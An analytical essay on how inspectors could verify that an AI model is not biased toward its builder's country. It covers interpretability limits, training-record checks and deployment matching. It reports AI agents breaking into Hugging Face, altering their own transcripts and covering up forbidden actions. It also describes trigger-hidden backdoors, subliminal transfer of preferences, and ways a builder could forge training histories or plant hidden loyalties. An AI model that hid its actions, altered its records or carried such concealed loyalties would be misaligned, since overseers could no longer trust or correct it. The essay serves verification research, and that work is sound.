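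Some parts of the model are more likely to be missing than others. A sparse autoencoder, for example, has a limited number of features, and training tends to use them for the concepts that reduce its average error most. If a concept is active at a fraction *r* of the positions in the autoencoder's training text, and leaving it out adds *s* to the squared error each time, then leaving it out raises the average error by *rs*. Omitting a concept that occurs once in a billion positions therefore adds a millionth as much error as omitting one with the same *s* that occurs once in a thousand, so the autoencoder will probably never learn a feature for the rarer concept. The internal trace of a backdoor's trigger would be a rare concept of this kind, with *r* equal to zero if the trigger never occurs in the training text.

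Nanda describes the inspector's difficulty as proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but to show that the model contains no mechanism for deception, they would have to rule one out in every part they haven't yet understood. He asks whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough.

How much confidence inspectors should gain from finding nothing depends on where a hidden mechanism is likely to be. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden bias, then come to understand 99% of the model perfectly and find no bias. If the bias were equally likely to lie anywhere, they could now be 99% confident that the model has none. But if half of all hidden biases lie in the unexplained 1%, their confidence should rise only to 67%. They can't tell which figure is right without knowing more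 about the part they haven't explained.

One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with anything hidden in it. Nanda replied that the part researchers claim to understand can also hide things. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction may carry information in the exact values of its features, or in features whose labels aren't quite accurate. He also worried about what might emerge from combining many small rules that each make sense alone. He granted that a stricter definition of "understand" might solve the problem, but doubted that anyone could reach 99.9% by that definition.

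### Findings without an answer key

Interpretability also lacks a ground truth to check its explanations against, as Nanda points out. Outside staged trials such as Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, nobody knows the right answer, so inspectors would not know how often their tools miss a real bias and so could not tell how much a clean result should reassure them. This is less of a problem for behavioral tests, because other people can read the transcript of a suspected violation and judge it for themselves.

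Inspectors could also find a bias that isn't there. Amodei hopes for an MRI for AI, but real MRI has a history of false findings. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the analysis tested many points in the brain without allowing for the number that would pass by chance.

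*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites similar results in AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene on a network can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

An inspector could easily repeat the salmon mistake. Suppose they check a million features to see whether each is more active when the model discusses companies from the builder state, and count any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. About 50,000 features would pass even if none had a real connection to those companies. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of features, so a result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tries. This keeps the risk of any false alarm to 5% at most, but it also screens out weak real effects.

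Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. Treaty inspectors could start by running their search on a network with random weights and on a model nobody suspects. If the search finds "national loyalty" in those too, finding it in a suspected model is not grounds for an accusation.

Researchers can also mislabel features. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might also respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no logical connection to the subject. Different teams have also produced different maps of the same model's features. A feature that one team labels "national loyalty" could turn out to respond to football reports.

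### Google DeepMind's change of direction

By then, Nanda's team had tried using sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). Unfamiliar prompts are the harder and more useful case, because a detector that works only on familiar ones adds little to a list of known attacks. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need much less compute. Because of this and related work, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

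*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results on other tasks. Simple methods spotted poor-quality data and misleading correlations about as well as sparse autoencoders, which had at first seemed good at both.

These results are a reason not to trust a tool just because its output looks meaningful. They are weaker evidence about searches for a bias that nobody has described, where inspectors would have no examples to train a probe on and sparse autoencoders might still help. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders could be useful for tasks they didn't try.

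In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and seven colleagues describe their team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a model's full mechanism from its numbers. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designs new ones only when those fail.

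In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes when it is being tested. In that work, simple steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, had worked better than more complex methods.

For a treaty, a suitable proxy task might be for a referee to plant a bias toward one country in a model and for inspectors to try to find it. Inspectors could then at least compare their tools, but a high score would show only how well a tool finds planted biases.

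In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect any other method to do so either. He therefore wants to combine methods that have different weaknesses. Suppose behavioral tests miss 20% of biased models and internal inspection misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 10% of biased models get past both. If inspection catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, 20% still get past both. Inspection is most useful where tests are weakest, for example in showing that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this.

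### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to fully understand neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact to produce behavior. Over the past year it has moved toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That means monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words, and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

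One reason for the shift is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will need tools that read activations directly.

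Another reason is that models have started to cause incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

Both reasons make internal inspection more valuable, but for monitoring and investigation rather than certification. Investigators start from an incident, so they can propose a cause, remove it, and see whether the behavior stops. Inspectors who want to certify a well-behaved model have no incident to explain. A full understanding of the model would help them most, but Anthropic's team has now moved away from that aim.

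The largest incident of 2026 shows how limited investigators' evidence may be. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning, and a message board the agents had used. The agents had looked into how to alter their own transcripts. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out more skillful ones that it had missed. It also could not question the main model involved.

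Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either METR's report or OpenAI's. He thinks this is partly because the tools are immature, and quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks in complex environments. Monitoring the model's written reasoning might have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI says its usual monitor of that reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day earlier, but it wasn't running.

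A treaty could at least preserve the evidence by requiring the builder to keep the weights of every deployed model and the inputs from any incident. Inspectors could later recompute the activations and examine them with better tools.

### Cammarata's case that networks are legible

Researchers may have given up too early on fully understanding neural networks. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, published an essay arguing that these networks look opaque largely because researchers had bad tools and too little imagination. His argument directly challenges the premise that explanations must stay incomplete.

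Cammarata starts with a famous neuron in a model that recognizes images. It responds to both animal faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now interprets the neuron as detecting pointy shapes, the Hindustan Times (2026) reports. It responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

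Cammarata explains many other odd mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One of his examples, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead group unrelated meanings that rarely occur together. If Cammarata is right, a patient observer can usually work out why a neuron's meanings belong together.

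In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, with details to follow in a companion paper.

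The way Cammarata decided that a neuron had one main meaning is a bigger weakness of the GPT-2 XL figure than sampling error. A random sample of 500 gives a margin of about four percentage points either way, but a broad enough description can make almost any mixture look unified. A good test would be to have other people use his descriptions to predict when each neuron responds to new text.

Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and "one main meaning" leaves room for small offshoots and weak responses that the description doesn't cover. Cammarata himself calls the Qwen figures preliminary, and he describes the idea that studying neurons in this way might be most of what researchers need as highly speculative.

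Nanda replied, according to the Hindustan Times, that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with one that responds to socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons and about 5 quadrillion groups of three, so nobody could check them one by one. For the example norm, a neuron for port bids and one for the builder's country might each have a clear and innocent meaning, while the bias would come from how later layers combine them.

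Cammarata expects a network to become easier to understand as more of it is explained. He compares the work to a crossword, where each answer limits what the others can be, and thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception. This hope is reasonable for mechanisms that the model uses often, because they connect to much of the rest of the network, but weaker for a rare trigger, which may connect to very little. If 3% of a model with a million neurons remained unexplained, there would still be 30,000 neurons to search for the trigger.

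The essay does weaken Nanda's forecast. He based it on what human researchers were likely to achieve, and said he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might do. Cammarata's results came partly from AI tools. If other researchers confirm them on frontier models and can explain how neurons work together, full understanding will seem much closer than it did in 2025. For now, the results concern the meanings of single neurons, but a certificate would have to cover the whole model's behavior.

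### What a treaty could do with internal findings

Inspectors can use a partial explanation. If a feature labeled "national loyalty" was active when the model ranked the builder state's port bid first, they would run two checks before reporting a violation. They would see whether the same feature is active in a model that nobody suspects, and whether weakening it in the first model changes the ranking.

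If the ranking did change, the inspectors would use the feature to choose their next tests, which can greatly reduce the number of questions they need. Suppose that when bids are equal, the model picks the builder state's company 60% of the time in comparisons that involve military ports and 50% of the time in the rest. If a tenth of the comparisons involve military ports, it picks that company 51% of the time overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, inspectors would need about 20,000 questions if they sampled every kind of bid, but about 200 if the feature led them to the military ports.

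Inspectors could also ask the inspected state to explain the finding. Anthropic traced a finding to its cause internally with Claude Opus 4.6, when descriptions of the model's activations pointed to Russian and led researchers to faulty training examples. A treaty could require the builder to search its training data for the cause of a finding and answer within a fixed time. The treaty would also need a way for inspectors to check that search, because a state with something to hide could claim to have found nothing.

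Results that show up in behavior are also more likely to convince other governments. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could persuade others that a model was deceptive by non-behavioral methods alone. Persuading a rival state would be even harder. An accused state could dismiss a suspicious feature as spurious, but it would have more trouble dismissing 200 comparisons that any treaty member could repeat.

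If inspectors searched the model's internals and found nothing, they would record what they looked for and which tools they used. That result could support a favorable report, but under the treaty it could not be the sole ground for declaring compliance, and the builder could not offer it in exchange for fewer tests. Behavioral tests can't certify a disposition either, so on this view the inspectors could report only that they had found no violation with the methods they used.

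The hardest case for such a treaty is a suspicious reading that persists even though every test finds nothing wrong. The model might have a bias with a trigger that the tests never included, or the reading might be an error. Penalizing builders for such readings would punish some honest ones, while ignoring the readings would make the inspection pointless. The treaty could instead give inspectors the right to run more tests and see more of the training data whenever a suspicious reading remains after the agreed checks, and delay any decision on compliance until they have done so.

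## The case for checking the training record and the deployed system instead

A right to see more of the training data does little to help inspectors if the builder can give them a doctored copy. Many researchers who study treaty verification start from this problem and leave the model's internals aside. They want inspectors to establish what the builder trained, with what data and code, and which model now answers users. Inspectors could check these facts about files and events without understanding how the model works.

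*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research institute RAND that has not yet been peer reviewed, sets out a detailed plan of this kind. The plan covers any rule that a treaty can express as a measurable property of a model, its data or its code, including norms about behavior if negotiators translate them into such properties. Baker and colleagues suggest, for example, requirements on a widely used model's input filters and on its fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of chosen examples that developers use in later training. A treaty might require the builder to fine-tune on an agreed collection of fairly judged port bids, and inspectors would check that it had.

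*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and American researchers, also examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check. This is hard to do for a goal like even-handedness, but a statement that the builder trained the model on a given set of files is already a concrete claim that someone can check.

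In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the report behind MIRI's summary, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that countries agree on behavior specifications that are good for one another, such as a rule that models refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is "probably feasible" for current systems after a few years of research and substantial effort, but it may be extremely difficult for future systems because it would run into the general problem of giving an AI the goals its developers intend. They advise against relying on current behavioral tests to confirm the result, partly because developers could corrupt them. Inspectors would also need evidence that the developer used the agreed training process and deployed the resulting model. MIRI adds that nothing yet stops a determined attacker who has the weights, as the developer always does,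 from bypassing a specification.

### Committing to a training record

Training adjusts the weights in a long series of steps. At step *i*, a program calculates the gradient *gᵢ*, which shows how the error on the current batch of data would change if each weight changed slightly. In the simplest version, it then updates the weights *Wᵢ* by the rule

*Wᵢ₊₁* = *Wᵢ* − *ηgᵢ*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Anyone who has the weights at one point, the next batches of data and the code can therefore repeat the following steps and should arrive at nearly the same weights.

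The builder would save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training. It would also compute a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, for every checkpoint, data file and piece of code, and send the hashes to the inspectors. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so the builder couldn't later swap the files without detection. The hashes reveal practically nothing about the files' contents, which stay with the builder until an inspection.

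A dishonest builder could commit to false files from the start, so inspectors would also recompute part of the training. For each randomly chosen pair of neighboring checkpoints, they would load the earlier one, run the committed code on the committed data, and compare the result with the later one. If the builder has falsified a fraction *f* of the segments between checkpoints and the inspectors recompute *s* of them, their chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*. Recomputing 300 segments gives a 95% chance if 1% of the segments are false, but only a 3% chance if one in 10,000 is false.

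How much computation the check takes depends on how often the builder saves a checkpoint. Suppose training took 100,000 chips three months. If the record has 10,000 segments, recomputing 300 of them takes 3% of the original computation, or 3,000 chips for three months. With a million segments, recomputing 300 takes only 30 chips for three months, but the builder has to store a million checkpoints, each of which may fill several terabytes.

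Chips also complicate the comparison because they may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which slightly changes the rounding errors. Inspectors have to allow some mismatch, and a builder could exploit that allowance. Over 10,000 segments, random errors of size *δ* would mostly cancel out, leaving a shift of about 100*δ*, but deliberate errors of the same size, all in one direction, would add up to 10,000*δ*. Inspectors should therefore check whether the mismatches in different segments point the same way. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

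### Fake histories

A successful recomputation shows that the declared data and code can produce the declared weights, but the builder might have produced them another way. For example, it could train a biased model in secret, then work backward to invent a clean training history that ends in the same weights.

Several defenses make it hard to forge a training history. Inspectors can require the builder to set the starting weights and the order of the data using random numbers it can't choose, which prevents any forgery that depends on a carefully arranged sequence. They can also test each checkpoint for memorization. A model usually does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it hasn't seen, so a checkpoint is suspect if it lacks this advantage on the data it was supposedly just trained on.

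A builder might instead splice together segments from separate training runs. Each segment would pass recomputation, and only the joins would be wrong. Random sampling would probably miss the joins, so inspectors would run tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checking for an abrupt jump in the weights.

The code could be deceptive too. A program might only appear to train while it copies in weights prepared earlier and disguised as data. It might also switch to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Inspectors could demand that the code follow the fixed structure of ordinary training, with separate parts that calculate the error, calculate the gradient and update the weights. They could then replace the gradient calculation with their own and see whether the result changes.

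Baker and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested these defenses in only a few experiments, and that someone may invent an attack that defeats them all. Reinforcement learning is a further problem because in much of it the model generates its own training data as it goes, so nobody can shuffle the data in advance. Developers often use this kind of training to shape a model's behavior, so inspectors of a norm would most want to verify this part of the record.

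### Computing that the record leaves out

An accurate record of one model doesn't rule out a second, undeclared model. Baker and colleagues therefore give inspectors four tasks: checking that the declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that the builder has no hidden data centers. A builder that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 95% of false records but only 20% of hidden data centers, the treaty offers roughly 20% protection.

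The plan has six layers, each of which could in principle handle all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips produce signed records of the models and data they ran | A capable state could probably defeat the features in current chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions require new hardware around the chips |
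| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, while trusted chips recompute part of the declared work | The readings leave a margin of error in which small projects could hide |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
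| National intelligence | Each state spies on the others' projects | Other states can't easily check the findings |

It will probably be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, and they draw on many potential informants. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

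Shih and colleagues sort verification differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they regard as complementary. On a plain reading of the terms, interviews count as oversight, recomputed training steps as proof, and secure chips as infrastructure. A training record would need all three: people to notice hidden projects, proof that the record is accurate, and hardware that neither side can tamper with. Shih and colleagues note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will require more research and testing.

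A more serious limit for a norm on favoritism is that very little training could break it. The RAND plan covers work that occupies thousands of chips for months, which is enough to find a secret frontier model. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand biased examples takes a tiny fraction of that computation. Baker and colleagues say their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it, and the biased examples could easily fit in the remaining 10%. Inspectors could narrow this gap by recomputing the final stretch of training in full. If the developer then added an undeclared round of fine-tuning, the released weights would differ from the last checkpoint in the record.

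### Matching the inspected model to the deployed one

That comparison works only if inspectors know which weights the builder has deployed. Scher and Thiergart propose using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code, to compute a hash of the model's weights and code and sign it with a secret key built into the chip. Inspectors would collect these hashes at the end of training, during their own tests and from the running service, and check that all three match. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take one to four years to develop. The equivalent feature on Nvidia's H100 chips then worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

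Changing a single weight completely changes a model's hash. Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, so a treaty would have to forbid or limit these changes. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof log of versions, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a small number of changes.

The hash should also cover everything deployed with the weights. Developers usually give a model standing instructions that users don't see, and one line in them could make an otherwise even-handed model favor the builder state's companies.

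Users can check which system answered them by having inspectors recompute the answers. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors rerun a random sample of a model's logged responses, and they expect that developers could remove the random variation between runs with little overhead. A foreign ministry could keep its own logs and choose which conversations to submit. If it had asked the model to compare three port bids, inspectors could rerun that conversation on the committed system to check whether that system had produced the answer. This would detect a special version of the model used only for that ministry on that day, but not a biased answer from the committed model.

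Inspectors must also know about every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to ensure this is to keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centers, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from taking them out.

### Giving inspectors access to secret weights

These checks give inspectors access to the developer's most valuable files, which interpretability also requires. Governments, meanwhile, are trying to restrict access to those files. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended common security guidelines for protecting model weights from theft. It also wanted the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

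Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside American laboratories with continuing access to training. But a government gives up much less by opening a company to its own regulator than by opening it to a rival state.

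One answer is to bring the inspectors to the weights. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting state supplies and runs the machines, so it can trust their results. The inspected state controls the room around them, blocking radio signals, monitoring every cable and searching people as they leave. Scher and Thiergart think this low-tech arrangement may suit inspections that go beyond a fixed set of questions, such as those that involve fine-tuning the model or examining its internals.

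The room protects the model's weights better than it protects the builder's training methods. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so an inspector who leaves with a megabyte of notes carries out at most a millionth of it. But a few pages of notes could describe a training method that took the builder years to develop.

Another answer is to have a computer do the inspection. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, one party can run agreed code on its private data and show the other only the result, with assurance that it used the right code and data. Trusted execution environments are a practical way to do this. The UK AI Security Institute has used them to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers such methods usable today for less sensitive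 computations on a limited scale, but says highly sensitive ones would require serious investment and perhaps a few years of intense effort. One reason is the hardware, since researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD chips.

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust hardware. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such proofs are possible but slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed a single input correctly. Proving every step of training for a model many times larger is far from feasible.

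Methods that reveal only a result suit tests that inspectors can write down in advance. In the audits that found hidden flaws in test models, auditors instead looked at some activations, formed a hunch and tried something else. A jointly built AI auditor might do this inside the sealed system and report only a verdict, after which the operators would erase its memory. Scher and Thiergart call such an auditor an "evaluations bot". But both states would have to trust the bot's own values, and they would be using it because they can't yet verify a model's values.

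Inspectors can bring a list of test questions with them, but they would have to build interpretability tools inside the facility and leave them there. This is because an activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it examines, as do both halves of a natural language autoencoder. Inspectors should publish the code they bring for these tools so that each side can search it for flaws. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some tests secret, because a builder that knows every test can prepare for them all.

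### Information barriers in warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict. They want to measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a warhead, but the measurements could reveal the design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a system to measure plutonium inside a closed device. An information barrier, a set of physical and electronic controls, would hide the readings and show inspectors only a green or red light. The system was meant to check simple criteria, such as whether the object held more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The governments never used it to inspect warheads.

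*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a barrier with no secret readings to guard. Many detectors each count neutrons that pass through the inspected object. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads each detector with a fixed total minus the count a genuine warhead would produce. If the object matches, every detector ends at that total, and the inspectors learn nothing about the design. To stop the owner from loading false counts, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on the inspected object and which on a warhead already known to be genuine.

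The method translates well to checking a model's identity but poorly to checking its values. A matching hash confirms identity while revealing practically nothing about the weights. For values, there is no equivalent of what the warhead tests relied on. The plutonium test used a physical threshold that both sides could agree on in advance, and nobody has a comparable quantity for favoritism. The neutron test used a genuine warhead for comparison, and nobody has a model known to be even-handed.

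*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI treaties to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparations include affordable, secure ways to check AI hardware without exposing secrets, and an incomplete early inspection system whose gaps states could close quickly if they later became willing. This conclusion applies to the chips and what they run, and the nuclear record offers no precedent for inspecting an object's motives.

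### Inspectors from states without frontier laboratories

The state that gave up its own frontier program would probably have few people who know how to do any of this, though money can solve part of the problem. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* compares Britain, which released one notable model in 2025, with the United States, which released 59. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, while the main American testing center has $15 million. A country can evidently build expertise without building frontier models, but $90 million is more than many governments could spend.

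Smaller states could jointly fund an agency, as they do for nuclear inspections. Its staff could practice on open models, including Sheshadri and colleagues' rebuilt Llama model, which has a hidden objective. The recomputed training steps would need dozens to thousands of chips, but only for a few months at a time. The agency could rent or borrow the chips if it could rule out tampering.

Britain and Norway set a useful precedent when they began working together in 2007 on ways to inspect the dismantling of warheads. They jointly built a prototype information barrier. Norway has no nuclear weapons, but its specialists helped design the barrier and so had their own reasons to trust it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes a scheme that combines simple verification hardware in each data center with a central facility that all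 parties check. Smaller states could help design both, as Norway did with the barrier.

A state could also rely on rivalry between the large powers. Baker and colleagues give the example of a third country that trusts the United States to catch Chinese violations, because doing so is in American interests, and trusts China to catch American ones. This should work fairly well for favoritism that harms the rival. If an American model steered a port contract to an American company over a Chinese bidder, China would have a strong reason to expose it. But if the losing bidder came from a small country, the two powers might not care.

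### What a correct record leaves open

Even if the inspectors have the true data and code, and the model in use is the one this training produced, they still don't know what the model learned. Two sets of experiments show how far the result of training can differ from what a reader of the data would expect.

Betley and colleagues published *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and an assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning the holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, about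 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some other models reached 50%. On a wider set of questions, the rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4o was about 6%.

The control experiments matter most to an inspector. Fine-tuning on secure code produced no such change, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user's request said it was for a computer security class. The assistant's answers were identical in both insecure-code data sets, so what the model learned depended on what the request implied about the assistant's intentions. An inspector who read the 6,000 examples would have expected the model to write bad code, but probably not to express a wish to enslave humanity.

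Betley and colleagues also hid the effect behind a trigger by training a model to write insecure code only when a certain tag appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about half the time with the tag and less than 0.1% of the time without it.

The data in those experiments contained something wrong, but Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that data can pass on a preference even when it contains nothing a reader could object to. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward.

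Misalignment spread the same way. When the lists came from a model with emergent misalignment, the copy gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Models trained on numbers from ordinary sources gave such answers less than 1% of the time.

The transfer usually failed when the two models had different origins, and a short derivation shows why a shared origin matters. Let a teacher model and a student model start from the same weights, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One small step of training the student to copy the teacher changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *J*ᵀ is the same table with its rows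 and columns exchanged. To see whether the student has moved toward the teacher, multiply this change by Δ:

Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖²

Whatever the subject of the input, the student moves toward the teacher or stays the same distance from it. The proof covers only a small training step from starting weights the student and teacher share, but it explains how training on lists of numbers can pass the teacher's preference for owls to the student.

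Developers routinely train models on text that other models wrote. A developer could make one copy of its model loyal to the developer's country, have that copy write thousands of arithmetic exercises, and train the released model on them. Every file in the training record would be genuine, and inspectors could read them all without finding any mention of a country. Nobody has shown that a loyalty this specific would carry over to the released model, but the results with owls and misaligned answers make it plausible.

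### What inspectors could do with a verified record

Defenders of the approach can reply that a verified training record still rules out a lot. It would show that the builder had not fine-tuned the model on a thousand rigged port bids, unless the builder had disguised them. If the treaty required the builder to declare any model that had written training data, the record would also show where the arithmetic exercises came from. Inspectors could then test that teacher model too, and a strong loyalty might be easier to detect in the teacher than in its student. A treaty could also require such data to come from a model with a different origin from the student's, since the loyalty then usually fails to transfer.

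The training record would help inspectors find the cause of a bias as well as detect it. Suppose that the released model prefers the builder state's companies in 51% of equal comparisons, and that the record contains 1,000 checkpoints. Inspectors could run the same comparisons on the checkpoint halfway through training, then search the earlier half if the bias is present and the later half if it isn't. If the bias appeared at one point and stayed, about ten rounds would trace it to the data between two neighboring checkpoints, a thousandth of the training data. Each round would need more than the 20,000 questions of a single test, because one wrong result would send the search into the wrong half.

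Inspectors who find suspicious data could repeat the training without it and see whether the bias disappears. This would take little compute for a set of 6,000 examples. In the insecure-code experiments, this test would have identified the cause even though no one could have predicted the effect.

Anthropic's hidden-objective audit supports this reply, since only the teams that could search the training data succeeded. A checkpoint from before the concealment training would have made the task even easier, because an inspector could have asked that version of the model about its objective. The teams could rely on their data because the organizers wanted a fair game, but treaty inspectors would need the hashes and recomputed steps to be equally sure of theirs.

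The reply is weakest for a bias that doesn't come from any particular file. The text that builders collect from the internet may describe one country's companies more warmly than another's, in millions of small ways that nobody planned. Each checkpoint would then be slightly more biased than the one before, and removing any thousandth of the data would change almost nothing. The builder could follow the agreed process exactly and still release a model that breaks the norm. Negotiators would have to decide beforehand whether that counts as a violation, because the builder would be compliant under a treaty that regulates only the training process.

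## Whether a model holds values that an inspector could identify

If a model absorbs a bias from millions of ordinary texts, no file in the training record would look suspicious. Inspectors would have to find the bias in the trained model, and they would first need to know what to look for. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief or a desire, and inspectors would look for different things depending on which answer they accepted.

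### Two accounts of a value

On the behavioral account, a value is a pattern of behavior across situations. A model values even-handedness if it treats countries alike when it ranks port bids, interprets treaties and checks code, including in untested cases. On the causal account, a value is an internal state that produces such a pattern, so two models might behave identically for different reasons, and only one might hold the value.

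Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces a similar divide to the 1970s. The philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behavior alone. David Lewis imagined an interpreter who had to work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. An inspector with black-box access is in Davidson's position, and one with white-box access is nearly in the position of Lewis's interpreter.

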